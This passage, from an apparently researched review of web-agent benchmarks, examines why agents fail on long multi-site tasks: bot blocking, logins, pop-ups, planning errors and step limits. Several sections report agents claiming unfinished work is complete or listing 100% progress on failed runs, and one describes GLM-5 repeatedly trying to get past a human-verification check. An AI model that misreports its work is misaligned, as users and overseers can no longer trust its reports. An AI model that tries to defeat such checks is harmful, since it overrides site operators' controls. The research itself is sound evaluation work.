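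Some of that decline is because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. Cuadron and Gupta therefore reran the same requests from the developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower. They also told agents after each failure only that the work had not passed and allowed one repair attempt, which raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. A fresh start on the broken code without the message did not help, so the mistake itself was the problem.

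Agents rarely found these mistakes without help. They usually declared a request finished when their code passed tests they had written, and those tests often missed the error. When asked to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A web agent may be able to check its work more easily than a coding agent. If it books a hotel for the wrong night, the confirmation page shows the date, but the agent still has to compare that date with the flight. The coding results show that undetected mistakes can lower later success even when the agent starts with a clear history, but they don't measure how often this happens on websites.

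### Changing only the number of websites

None of these experiments varies only the number of websites. Several found a decline in success without adding any websites. The running totals and the coding chains don't involve browsing, and CompWoB joins tasks within one simulated environment. Success can therefore fall without extra websites, though they could make the fall steeper.

The long-history experiment comes closest to testing a change of site, but it also adds text. To separate the two effects, researchers could run one condition that adds the unrelated history but leaves the browser on the original website, and another that moves the browser to an unrelated website without adding any history. If success fell mainly in the second condition, the agents' difficulty would be returning to the right site rather than handling a long history.

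A fuller test would put the same work on different numbers of sites. Using self-hosted copies, testers could put the hotel and the rental car on one travel website or on two, keeping the prices, the number of clicks and the details to carry forward the same. They could give the two sites the same page design and then different ones, to measure how much of any drop in success comes from learning a new layout. The health questions in *GTA* partly follow this plan, but they differ from one pair of sites to the next.

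## Measurements on live websites: logins, blocked access and changing pages

A test on copied websites could isolate the effect of the number of sites, but it would leave out obstacles found on real ones, such as codes sent to the user's phone and blocks on visitors that look automated. On the live web, an agent can fail because a site blocks it (a failure of access) or because it gets in and does the task badly (a failure of competence). A better model can fix failures of competence but often not failures of access.

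### What each new site can put in the way

Many sites show prices to anyone but require an account for a purchase or booking. An agent that has the password can usually fill in the login form. Two-factor sign-in also requires a code from the user's phone, and the agent can't see the code unless the user passes it on. The request for the code often comes at checkout, after the agent has done most of the task.

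Sites also try to keep out automated visitors. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes several methods. A site can publish rules for automated visitors in a robots.txt file. Many AI crawlers follow these rules, but web agents often don't. A site can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, or use a service such as Turnstile, which examines the browser and its behaviour in the background. Turnstile comes from Cloudflare, a hosting and security company that 22.7% of websites used as of May 2026.

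Other obstacles slow an agent down without blocking its access. On each site, a cookie notice or pop-up covers the page until the agent dismisses it. Each site also arranges its menus, date pickers and filters differently. Prices and availability can change between the agent's first visit and its last.

How much a site adds to the risk of failure depends on what the agent does there. An agent can check the drive time to Santa Barbara without an account, but it probably needs one to reserve the hotel. Two tasks with five sites each can therefore differ greatly in how many times the agent could be stopped.

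### The chance of getting through every site

If a task requires all of its sites, and each site is equally likely to stop the agent regardless of the others, the pⁿ formula also gives the agent's chance of getting through every site. Here p is the chance of getting through one site, and n is the number of sites.

| Chance that a site stops the agent | 1 site | 2 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
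| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

These are upper limits on success, since the agent still has to do the work correctly.

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) give the best recent measurement of blocking in *Detecting Bot Detection*. Around the start of March 2026, they loaded the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites in four browser set-ups and counted how often the server refused. Servers refused Chromium running without a visible window on 15.2% of the sites, and the other three set-ups on about 7%. More than 2,000 of the addresses never answered, for technical reasons. Among those that returned either a page or a refusal, the refusal rates were about 22% for Chromium without a window and 10% for the other set-ups.

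Websites may refuse web agents more or less often than they refused the study's crawler. The study ran ordinary crawling software in a German data centre, and a browser on a home connection may be refused less often. But the crawler never tried to log in or pay, and the study counted a page as a success if it loaded normally and then showed a CAPTCHA. About 18% of the sites that refused may also have had another reason, such as a restriction on visitors from abroad.

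Blocks on different sites also aren't independent. Gundelach and colleagues found that they depend mainly on the company that delivers the site. At least one set-up was refused on 37% of the sites delivered by Cloudflare and 26% of those delivered by Akamai, but on only 5% of those hosted by Google. If one company protected all five sites in a task and treated the agent the same way on each, a 5% blocking rate would leave a 95% chance of getting through, not 77%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance of getting through when blocks tend to occur together.

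A block is also likely to recur. Of the 750 sites that blocked at least one of the three less-blocked set-ups, 717 also blocked the fourth. Repeated runs of the same task, even on different days, will therefore tend to end the same way.

The calculation matters less when the agent can choose its sources, as Opus 4.6 did when it took the yoga timetable from an archive. An agent that has to book a particular hotel on a particular site cannot switch to another source.

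Sites could also start blocking far more agents without adding new technology. Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of the sites they loaded successfully ran checks whose only use is to detect automation. Most of those sites let the browser in anyway.

### Tasks that change something on a live site

Skyvern's *Web Bench* (2025) was an early attempt to count access failures separately. Skyvern makes a browser agent and built the test with Halluminate, another company in the field. The test has 5,750 tasks on 452 popular sites. Agents had at most 50 steps, and people checked the results. Every agent did much worse on tasks such as logging in, filling in forms and downloading files than on tasks that only required reading. The ranking calls for some caution because Skyvern's own agent did best on the tasks that change data, and the agents tested are now long out of date.

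Skyvern found that agents' main access problems were blocked pages, unsolved CAPTCHAs and refused logins, including cases where Google's sign-in recognised the agent as a bot. Many people use one Google account on several sites, so a single refusal could lock an agent out of all of them. But Skyvern attributed most of the poor results on tasks that change data to the agents themselves, which reported unfinished work as complete or couldn't find the right part of the page to click. Some failures involved both kinds of problem, as when agents clicked "Submit" and assumed they had finished, although a CAPTCHA had appeared.

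*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying groceries, booking an appointment or applying for a job, across 144 live platforms. A person first completed every task, which showed that all of them were possible, and the median time was less than five minutes. When an agent sends the final order or application, the test software intercepts it before it reaches the site. A model then compares the agent's run with the person's. Its judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of tasks.

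Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how difficult the websites were, because the model usually stopped after a few actions, and in at least half of its runs the browser never requested a page. GPT-5.4 completed 80% of the easy tasks in Odysseys.

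Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and assigned one or more causes to each.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot defence | 8 |
| Stopped just before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Made up details for a form | 2 |

The failures caused by bot defences are clearly access failures, but those in the login group may not all be. In the example given for that group, the agent logged in to Instacart, a grocery service, and then stopped, although nothing had blocked it. Access therefore explains between 8 and 13 of the 26 failures, depending on how many of the login failures are counted.

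If the sample is typical of all 102 of Sonnet 4.6's failures, blocks and logins caused it to fail 20% to 33% of the tasks, and it completed 42% to 50% of the rest. Access problems would then explain a large part of its low score, but many of its failures had other causes.

That loss is several times the 5% in the calculation above, and most *ClawBench* tasks involve a single platform. With a 20% loss per site, an agent that had to submit something on five sites would get through all of them about a third of the time. Most multi-site tasks, however, require a submission on only one or two sites.

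Logins probably reduce success more than *ClawBench* suggests, because it left out tasks that always require a phone code or an identity document. Some of the remaining tasks still ended when the site asked for a one-time code, email verification or billing details.

A block can also use up steps that the agent needs elsewhere. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, and Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the difference to agents that kept retrying when they met a bot defence. In one run, the user asked GLM-5 to submit a rental application on Zillow, a property site. GLM-5 recognised a check that visitors were human, spent many turns trying to get past it, and then moved to a different property site, where it submitted nothing. On a task with five sites and one step budget, an agent that did this on the second site could run out of steps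 before it reached the fifth.

*ClawBench* now also has a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. As of May 2026, TIGER-Lab's leaderboard had one entry for this set, a model listed as Owl Alpha. It reached the final request in 63 tasks, but the request was correct in only 24. In at least 39 of its 106 failures, then, the site did not block the agent before the final request.

Current models do much better on some live-web tests. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of the 100 tasks in the company's own benchmark, which includes searching, filling in forms and handling downloaded files. Of the 20 failures, 16 were wrong results and four were timeouts. The tasks differ from those in *ClawBench*, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much agents have improved.

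### Unfamiliar menus and settings that are already right

*WebSP-Eval* (Viswanathan Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents find their way around a site and notice its current settings. The agents had to change privacy and security settings on 28 live sites, for example by turning off email notifications or making a profile private. The software signed them in first whenever a task needed an account, and the team left out sites that required two-factor sign-in, so most failures reflect the agents' ability rather than login problems.

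The researchers gave each task in two versions, with and without directions to the right menu. For 62 tasks, they also varied whether the settings were on or off at the start but kept the instruction the same. The last two columns of the table cover only those 62 tasks, in the version without directions.

| Model | All tasks, with directions | All tasks, without directions | Settings on at the start | Settings off at the start |
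|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | 76.5% | 79% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 60.5% | 66% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 50.0% | 52% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.5% | 43.0% | 35% | 39% |

Directions helped every model, but most improved only modestly. Unfamiliar menus therefore make each new site somewhat harder, though agents often failed even when they knew where to go.

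The starting state mattered more for several models. Most of the 62 tasks included turning a setting off. When the setting was already off, agents often clicked anyway and turned it on, although checking it and leaving it alone should have been easier. This problem had nearly disappeared in Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model.

Switches caused failures far more often than links. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because of a switch in 46 of the 98 tasks that involved one, but because of a link in only 16 of the 172 tasks that involved one. Page design could also cause a capable agent to fail. On the games platform Steam, Gemini 3 Pro turned off the right notifications but never scrolled down to the "Save Changes" button, so the site discarded the changes.

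A multi-site task gives an agent more chances to make this kind of error, because each site may remember something from the user's last visit. A hotel site might already have "free cancellation" ticked, for example. An agent that clicks the box without first looking at whether it is ticked would remove the filter, and the search would still return plausible hotels.

### Adding pop-ups, errors and other disruptions on purpose

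Some researchers run the same tasks with and without a disruption, such as a pop-up, because live tests can't show how an agent would have done without it. *StressWeb* does this on ten self-hosted sites with 149 tasks, eight models and a limit of 100 steps. The table gives averages over the eight models, alongside the number of steps graduate students needed for the same tasks.

| Change to the site | Checkpoints passed by agents | Agent steps | Human steps |
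|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Redundant or misleading page code | 50% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 46% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail 35% of the time | 46% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Buttons need a double click, and the site says so | 31% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26% | 91 | 7.7 |

The students passed every checkpoint in every condition. Pop-ups added fewer than three steps for the students and about 11 for the agents. If each of five sites added 11 steps, an agent would use 55 steps of a 100-step budget on pop-ups, although real sites may show fewer pop-ups than the test did. The double-click rule hurt the agents' performance most, but few real websites work that way, so this result is better evidence that agents are slow to learn an unfamiliar rule than that such rules are a common cause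 of failure.

These were 2025 models, and they missed nearly half of the checkpoints even on undisturbed pages. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that disruptions still hurt newer models. It tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. The 42 kinds of disruption included pop-ups, slow loading and confusing labels. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

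Success fell for every agent, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original level. An agent that completed 50% of the undisturbed tasks would complete about 43% after the smallest drop and 11% after the largest. Six of the agents used the same model, so much of that range probably comes from differences in their harnesses. The drops might also have been smaller with a higher step limit, since the test stopped each run after ten steps and closing a pop-up used one of them.

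*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated technical faults with software placed between the agent and the website. The software could delay a page and then show a connection error, or return a server error. Reloading was the sensible response to both. The agents used GPT-4o on three benchmarks: WebArena, REAL (a set of replica sites) and WebVoyager, which runs on 15 live sites. A repeat of the test added an instruction to refresh the page after an error.

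| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Many of the agents gave up early. With a network error, the average WebArena run lasted about three steps instead of 13. On WebVoyager, the added instruction restored nearly all of the lost success, so most of the loss there came from agents not trying again. The instruction helped less on WebArena and made almost no difference to network errors on REAL. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the size of these drops probably doesn't apply to current agents.

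Kara and colleagues report that the agents usually dealt correctly with a harmless pop-up that had a close button. But when a deceptive pop-up offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked to accept in 109 of 112 tasks and landed on an unrelated website. Some runs then continued the task there, which is another way an agent working across several sites can end up on the wrong one.

### Prices and facts that change between visits

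A price that an agent copies correctly may be out of date by the time someone checks it. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. In each of its 77 tasks, the agent chooses its own sources and produces finished work, such as a travel plan or a product comparison. A model judges the work after checking the agent's claims against the live pages that the agent cites.

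The researchers saved a set of answers to all 77 tasks and scored it three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The answers had not changed, so the drop came from changes on the web. Some of it may reflect pages that had become unreachable, which the judge treats as unverified, rather than facts that had become false. New runs 30 days apart showed no steady decline, so the tasks themselves had not become harder.

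A loss of 7.6 points in 30 days is about a quarter of a point per day. Most agent runs take minutes or hours, so on average very little of an answer should go out of date during a run. Flight and hotel listings can change much faster, so an agent that finds a room early should check it again before finishing the itinerary. For most tasks, changing content is a bigger problem for testers who reuse old answers than for the agent.

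The scores also show how agents perform when they can usually replace a blocked source with another. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. Even the strongest agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. These failures reflect the agents' competence rather than blocked access.

### How much of the decline blocked access can explain

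These results come from tests and crawls. Agents may do better in everyday use, because a person can sign in first or enter a code when a site requires one. But people also want help with banking and other accounts that the tests leave out, which may lower the success rate. Records of everyday use would settle whether agents do better or worse if they listed the sites involved in each task and whether the agent could access each one.

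Blocked access can't explain the declines on benchmarks that host their own sites. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own web services partly to avoid bot defences and changing layouts, yet none of the four models in its breakdown by task length completed any of the longest tasks. WebArena's sites are copies too, so the gap between its single-site and cross-site tasks must have another cause.

Odysseys runs on the live web but excludes tasks that needed a login. Sites could still block the agents, and the hard tasks use more sites where this could happen. However, giving an agent more steps rarely removes a block. With 200 steps instead of 100, Opus 4.6 completed 64.5% of 76 hard tasks. Blocked sites could therefore have caused failure on at most the remaining 35.5%, unless the extra steps let it find the same information elsewhere.

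## Studies of run records: where long tasks go wrong

Blocked sites explain only part of the decline, so researchers also look for causes in the agent's own behaviour. They read the record of a run, which contains every action, the pages the agent saw and often the model's notes. A pass-or-fail score includes none of this. In one task from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, agents had to find a colleague's message in a team chat and react to it with a fire emoji. Microsoft's Fara-7B never found the message, while Alibaba's GUI-Owl found it but added the wrong emoji. Both scored zero, even though GUI-Owl went wrong only at the last click.

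### The first error that mattered

The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* looked for the earliest mistake, omission or unfounded belief that clearly lowered the agent's chance of finishing in the steps it had left. If an agent planning the Santa Barbara trip notes the wrong airport at step 12 and runs out of steps at step 100 while comparing cars, this rule places the failure at step 12, even though the record ends with a step limit.

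The team read GPT-5.5's runs on 165 tasks, with at most 25 actions each. The automatic check had marked 114 of them as failures, but 12 of those had succeeded. The table groups the main causes of the other 102 failures.

| What went wrong first | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated scrolling, actions, searches or page visits without progress | 44 |
| Answered or guessed before finding the evidence | 16 |
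| Ran out of steps before reaching the right page | 13 |
| Gave an action the browser could not carry out | 9 |
| Left a form or edit unfinished | 8 |
| Chose the wrong item or value | 6 |
| Clicked without effect and did not recover | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

Reviewers gave the agent's own notes the least weight, and the notes often overstated its progress. In seven of the failed runs, the notes listed progress as 100%. Reviewers also measured progress in 40 failed runs that had used all 25 actions. At their best point, these runs had completed 56% of their subgoals on average, and none had completed them all.

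Getting stuck was also the most common failure in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), accounting for about 42% to 49% of failures for each of three agents. *WebNavigator* (2026) found a different pattern on WebArena, using a harness that picks out the page the agent needs. Its team read every failed run by Gemini 2.5 Pro in several of the benchmark's domains. In 58.7% of these runs, the agent reached the right page but then made a mistake there, such as missing a constraint. Only 9.1% ran out of steps, and another 19.8% failed because of faulty reference answers or website errors.

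The kinds of failure therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. An agent that gets help finding pages has fewer chances to get lost, so a larger share of its failures come later. GPT-5.5's results also reflect its set-up. It completed only 38% of the tasks even after the corrections, and some of its failures were little more than formatting errors. In one run, it worked out a driving time by its fourth step but gave its final reply in a format the harness couldn't read.

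### WebStep: finding the right item and acting on it

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark that automates this kind of diagnosis. It has 1,800 tasks, 180 on each of ten sites, including an email service, a shop and a housing site. The formal model behind each site records every meaningful step, such as opening a listing or applying a filter, so nobody has to label the runs afterwards.

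Every task has exactly one correct item. The benchmark reports three measures besides overall success:

- Exploration is the share of tasks in which the last item the agent opened before its final action was the correct one.
- Execution is the success rate among the tasks where exploration succeeded.
- Information coverage is the share of relevant facts the agent had seen by the time it acted.

Overall success is roughly exploration multiplied by execution.

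| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Information coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The three small agents have nearly the same success rate, but UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl and then makes more mistakes with it. Exploration accounts for most failures for every agent, about 60% for the two strongest and at least 80% for the others.

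The stage where agents fail most also varies by site. Sonnet 4.6 found the right product in 98.9% of the shopping tasks but completed only 83.7% of those. On the housing site, GPT-5.4 found the right property in only 70% of tasks but completed 95% of those.

WebStep counted a run as a success if the agent reached the right item with enough information, even if it never placed the order or sent the message. On ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 often stopped just before submitting, so WebStep probably understates how often agents fail at the final step.

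To locate the decisive error, the team compared successful and failed runs of the same task. They matched two runs wherever both reached the same state of the site. The last state they share before they separate is the bifurcation point. The runs can separate there in three ways:

- **Wrong branch:** both agents continue, but the failing one takes a different step.
- **Premature commit:** the failing agent takes its final action while the successful one keeps looking.
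- **Delayed commit:** the successful agent finishes while the failing one carries on.

Agents most often started down a wrong branch by opening the wrong item's page (33% to 79% of wrong branches, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl also often did so by applying a filter (31%), and Fara and UI-TARS by starting another search (30%). When agents committed too early, they had usually skipped opening an item or looking at another part of the site. In these cases, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely skipped a needed search, but the small agents did so 10% to 16% of the time.

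Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task is more consistent than relying on a reader's judgment, but the point where the two runs separate isn't always where the failed run went wrong. An agent may take a different but workable route and make its mistake five steps later. The comparison also requires a successful run, so it can't be used on tasks that every agent fails.

### More exploration on a single site

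WebStep makes exploration harder by adding distractors, which look like the correct item in a list but differ in a detail shown only on their own pages. For example, an agent looking for a bag from a particular seller may have to open the pages of several bags with the same name and price. The table shows exploration success.

| Agent | Answer visible in the list | Item pages needed | One distractor | Three distractors |
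|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1% | 88.3% | 98.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.4% | 59.4% | 78.2% | 51.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.7% | 44.2% | 53.8% | 37.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 60.5% | 35.2% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| Fara-7B | 58.6% | 38.9% | 64.1% | 32.8% |

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* is only partly right that agents perform alike on easy tasks and diverge as tasks demand more exploration. The small agents score alike when the answer is visible in the list, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are already 31 to 37 points ahead of them. That lead grows to between 42 and 53 points when agents have to open item pages. With more distractors, the small agents score closer together, at around 35%, while Qwen3.5 falls much further behind the leaders.

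WebStep kept agents within one website by disabling web searches and moves to other sites, and the shortest solutions took at most about ten recorded steps. It shows that success can fall because an agent has more to look through, even when no site is added. It can't show how switching sites or carrying a result from one to the next affects success.

Its figures do suggest how exploration errors could add up across sites. If a task required choosing the right item on two sites, and the choices were independent, Sonnet 4.6 would get both right about 83% of the time and Qwen3.5 about 44%. The real rates could be lower, because a wrong choice on the first site can mislead the search on the second.

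### HORIZON and its seven causes

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer and classified the failures. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and robot arms. For websites, they built longer versions of WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had always completed. In one combined request, the agent must find customers' opinions of a brush and the costs of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order.

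GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 24.1% of 767 web runs, and success fell sharply after only a few websites or steps were added. A language model then classified the failures using a list of seven causes.

| Cause | What it means | Share of web failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | The agent skips a subgoal, takes subgoals in the wrong order or chooses the wrong action | 74.9% |
| Environment | A page changes or fails, or the agent doesn't notice a change | 11.3% |
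| Memory limitation | Earlier information no longer fits in the context | 6.2% |
| Instruction error, false assumption or catastrophic forgetting | The agent misreads the request, invents a fact or overlooks an instruction still in its context | 7.6% together |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | 0% |

The zero in the last row is surprising, since Wang and colleagues give compounding errors as a main reason why long tasks fail. Across all four domains, the judge used this label for about one of 1,995 failed runs. Compounding errors may be more common than this count. In the examples they print, Wang and colleagues label the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong. If the judge did the same, it would have recorded a bad plan that followed from an earlier mistake as a planning error.

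"Planning error" is also such a broad category that it is hard to tell from the 74.9% figure what to fix. It covers both an agent that never planned to check a hotel's distance from the airport and one that planned to but clicked the wrong button.

The evidence for the causes is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because Wang and colleagues compared the judge with a person on only 40 failed runs. The two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.84), but two people who labelled 40 runs agreed less with each other (0.61). The judge may therefore have matched one person's reading of the categories rather than one that others share.

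HORIZON's main text attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions, but the figures in its appendix give about 15%. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their full results break causes down by domain and model, not by length. HORIZON is therefore good evidence that performance drops as tasks grow, but not good evidence that the causes of failure change.

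### What agents left undone on Odysseys

Jang and colleagues describe more specific failures on Odysseys and give counts for runs that met none of the task's requirements. Opus 4.6 had 12 such runs, and in six of them it kept gathering information until it reached the 100-step limit and never wrote the document the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 had seven, and in four of them it wrote a long plan that named the right pages and facts, then ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

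Opus 4.6 seems to have misjudged when to stop researching. GPT-5.4's early exits are less clearly specific to long tasks, because it also tended to stop early on the much shorter tasks in ClawBench.

These runs are a small and extreme sample. Opus 4.6 missed at least one requirement on 111 of the 200 tasks, so its 12 zero-score runs are about a ninth of its failures, while GPT-5.4's seven are about a twentieth of its own. Opus 4.6's runs with partial credit averaged 97.4 steps, which suggests that many of them also ended before the work was finished. Jang and colleagues used a coding agent to flag interesting examples and draft descriptions, which they then reviewed, so the examples may be more striking than a typical run.

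Opus 4.6 solved many of the tasks when given a larger step budget, but it still failed 47 of the 200 with a limit of 200 steps. About 28 of those runs ended before the limit, so a shortage of steps can't explain all the failures. Jang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to three patterns.

The most common failure was again that the agent did research but never produced what the task asked for. On a task about a birthday weekend in New York, Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and filtering baseball games. It never opened the pages for individual games to record prices and never wrote the summary.

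In other runs, the agent abandoned useful progress to try a shortcut that failed. In one, after opening seven or eight pages about clinical trials, it tried to fetch the data with a program instead. The document stayed empty, and the run failed all seven requirements.

The third pattern was running out of steps partway through a list. Opus 4.6 spent about 175 steps on one university's graduate programme and never got to comparing it with others. Jang and colleagues don't say how many failures fit each pattern.

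### Long sequences and wide tasks

The graduate-programme task is wide, meaning it repeats similar work for many separate items. The Santa Barbara trip is a long sequence where most steps need an earlier result, so an early mistake does more damage than in a wide task. The harder problem in a wide task is dividing the available steps among the items and keeping count of them.

Jang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero on every Odysseys task that covered 10 to 30 venues, such as the trip to all 30 baseball stadiums. The models often got stuck in the first phase, such as collecting schedules, and never reached the flights, hotels or document. GPT-5.4 had only seven zero-score runs, so there can be at most seven such tasks.

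The test also made these tasks nearly impossible. By the earlier count, the stadium trip needs 119 lookups. Opus 4.6 takes one action per step and had 100 steps, so it could finish only by getting several answers from one page. The scoring is also strict, since an agent that found games at 25 of the 30 stadiums would get no credit for the requirement to cover them all. The agents may therefore have done useful work despite scoring zero, although a person short of time would probably have handed in a partial itinerary.

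HORIZON makes the same distinction when it lengthens tasks. Depth extension adds necessary steps to a task, while breadth extension combines independent tasks into one request. Wang and colleagues consider breadth more suitable for the web, so the collapse in their web results may be due more to the difficulty of handling several tasks at once than to that of following a long sequence of steps. A fair comparison would need wide and sequential web tasks with the same number of actions.

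Wide tasks may also be harder in a browser than at a terminal, because a web agent may have to open 30 pages, while one terminal command can process 30 files.

### One label for several errors

Even a careful reader may be unable to attribute a failed run to a single cause. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks that don't involve web browsing, examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and allowed more than one label per run. It found poor exploration in 38, memory problems in 27 and repeated invalid actions in 13, which is at least 78 labels for 47 runs. If each run had been limited to one label, many of these would have been discarded, and the reported share of each cause would have depended on which labels were kept.

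Two of Wang and colleagues' web examples show how arbitrary the choice of explanation can be. In both, the agent sees that a cancelled order cost $365.42, leaves for the video games section without reporting the amount, and later returns to look for the same order. They attribute one failure to accumulated earlier errors and the other to a loss of working memory. Both explanations fit the actions, so the actions alone can't show which is right.

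Gaur and Lane add that studies usually label a failure by the agent's wrong action, though the cause may be something the agent read earlier. For example, irrelevant page text could overload the context and lead to a wrong click. They have no data on how often this happens, but the point applies to most of these studies because a run record shows what was on the page and what the agent did next, but not which part of the page influenced the decision.

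Researchers could test a suspected cause by correcting the error and replaying the run from just before it. If the agent finished the trip task after its airport note was changed from Burbank to LAX, the wrong note probably caused the original failure. Researchers would need several replays, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the correction. Replaying runs is much easier on self-hosted sites than on the live web.

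## Tests of remedies: more steps, code, memory and divided work

Replaying a corrected run tests a suspected cause of failure only in that run. To test a cause across a benchmark, researchers change the agent's set-up and count how many more tasks succeed. If agents fail because they run out of steps, for example, raising the step limit should help. A gain is stronger evidence about the cause when the change is narrow, but most published remedies change several things at once.

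### Doubling the step budget

Raising the step limit is the narrowest of these changes. Jang and colleagues raised it from 100 to 200 agent steps, ran Opus 4.6 on all 200 Odysseys tasks, and recorded the perfect rate at several points.

| Agent steps | Perfect rate, all 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The original step limit had stopped 78 of Opus 4.6's runs. Raising it added about 65 completed tasks, so most of the interrupted runs probably just needed more steps. About 28 runs ended in failure before step 200, so allowing even more steps could not raise the success rate above 86%.

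The larger budget raised the perfect rate on the 76 hard tasks from about 10% to 64.5%, closing about three-fifths of the gap with the easy tasks. Much of this model's decline from easy to hard tasks therefore occurred because the smaller budget cut runs short.

Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing from the same extra steps on the same 76 tasks. It had completed one task (1.3%) by step 100 and no more by step 200. About eight of its runs were still going at the end, but even if all of them had later succeeded, its success rate would have been only 11.8%. More steps help only if an agent is making progress, however slowly, and Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B often switched back and forth between tabs without finishing any of the items it had to cover.

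Steps also take time. A 100-step run took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes, so 200 steps would take about an hour at the same pace. Jang and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, trajectory efficiency, which divides the rubric score for each task by the number of agent steps and averages the results over all tasks. An agent that meets every requirement in 30 steps gets 3.3% for that task, and one that needs 100 steps gets 1%.

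| Model | Perfect rate | Average steps | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.5% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5% | 78.3 | 0.75% |

An agent can raise its efficiency score by stopping early. GPT-5.4 Mini scores higher than Opus 4.6, although it completed less than a quarter as many tasks. With a limit of 200 steps, Opus 4.6's efficiency was almost unchanged at 1.08%. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that it keeps doing useful work after step 100. The rise in its perfect rate is better evidence, because the efficiency average also includes the many short runs that the higher limit did not affect.

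GPT-5.4 can't have fallen behind Opus 4.6 because it took too few actions. GPT-5.4 often returns several actions per step, so its 64 steps contain roughly 130 actions, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6.

### Writing browser code instead of clicking

*Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, lets an agent do much more in each step by giving it a terminal instead of an open browser window. At each step, the model writes a command or a short program, often using Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. The harness runs it and returns the output, error messages and any screenshots the program took. The program can start a browser, carry out dozens of actions and close it. Only the code, logs and other saved files persist from one step to the next.

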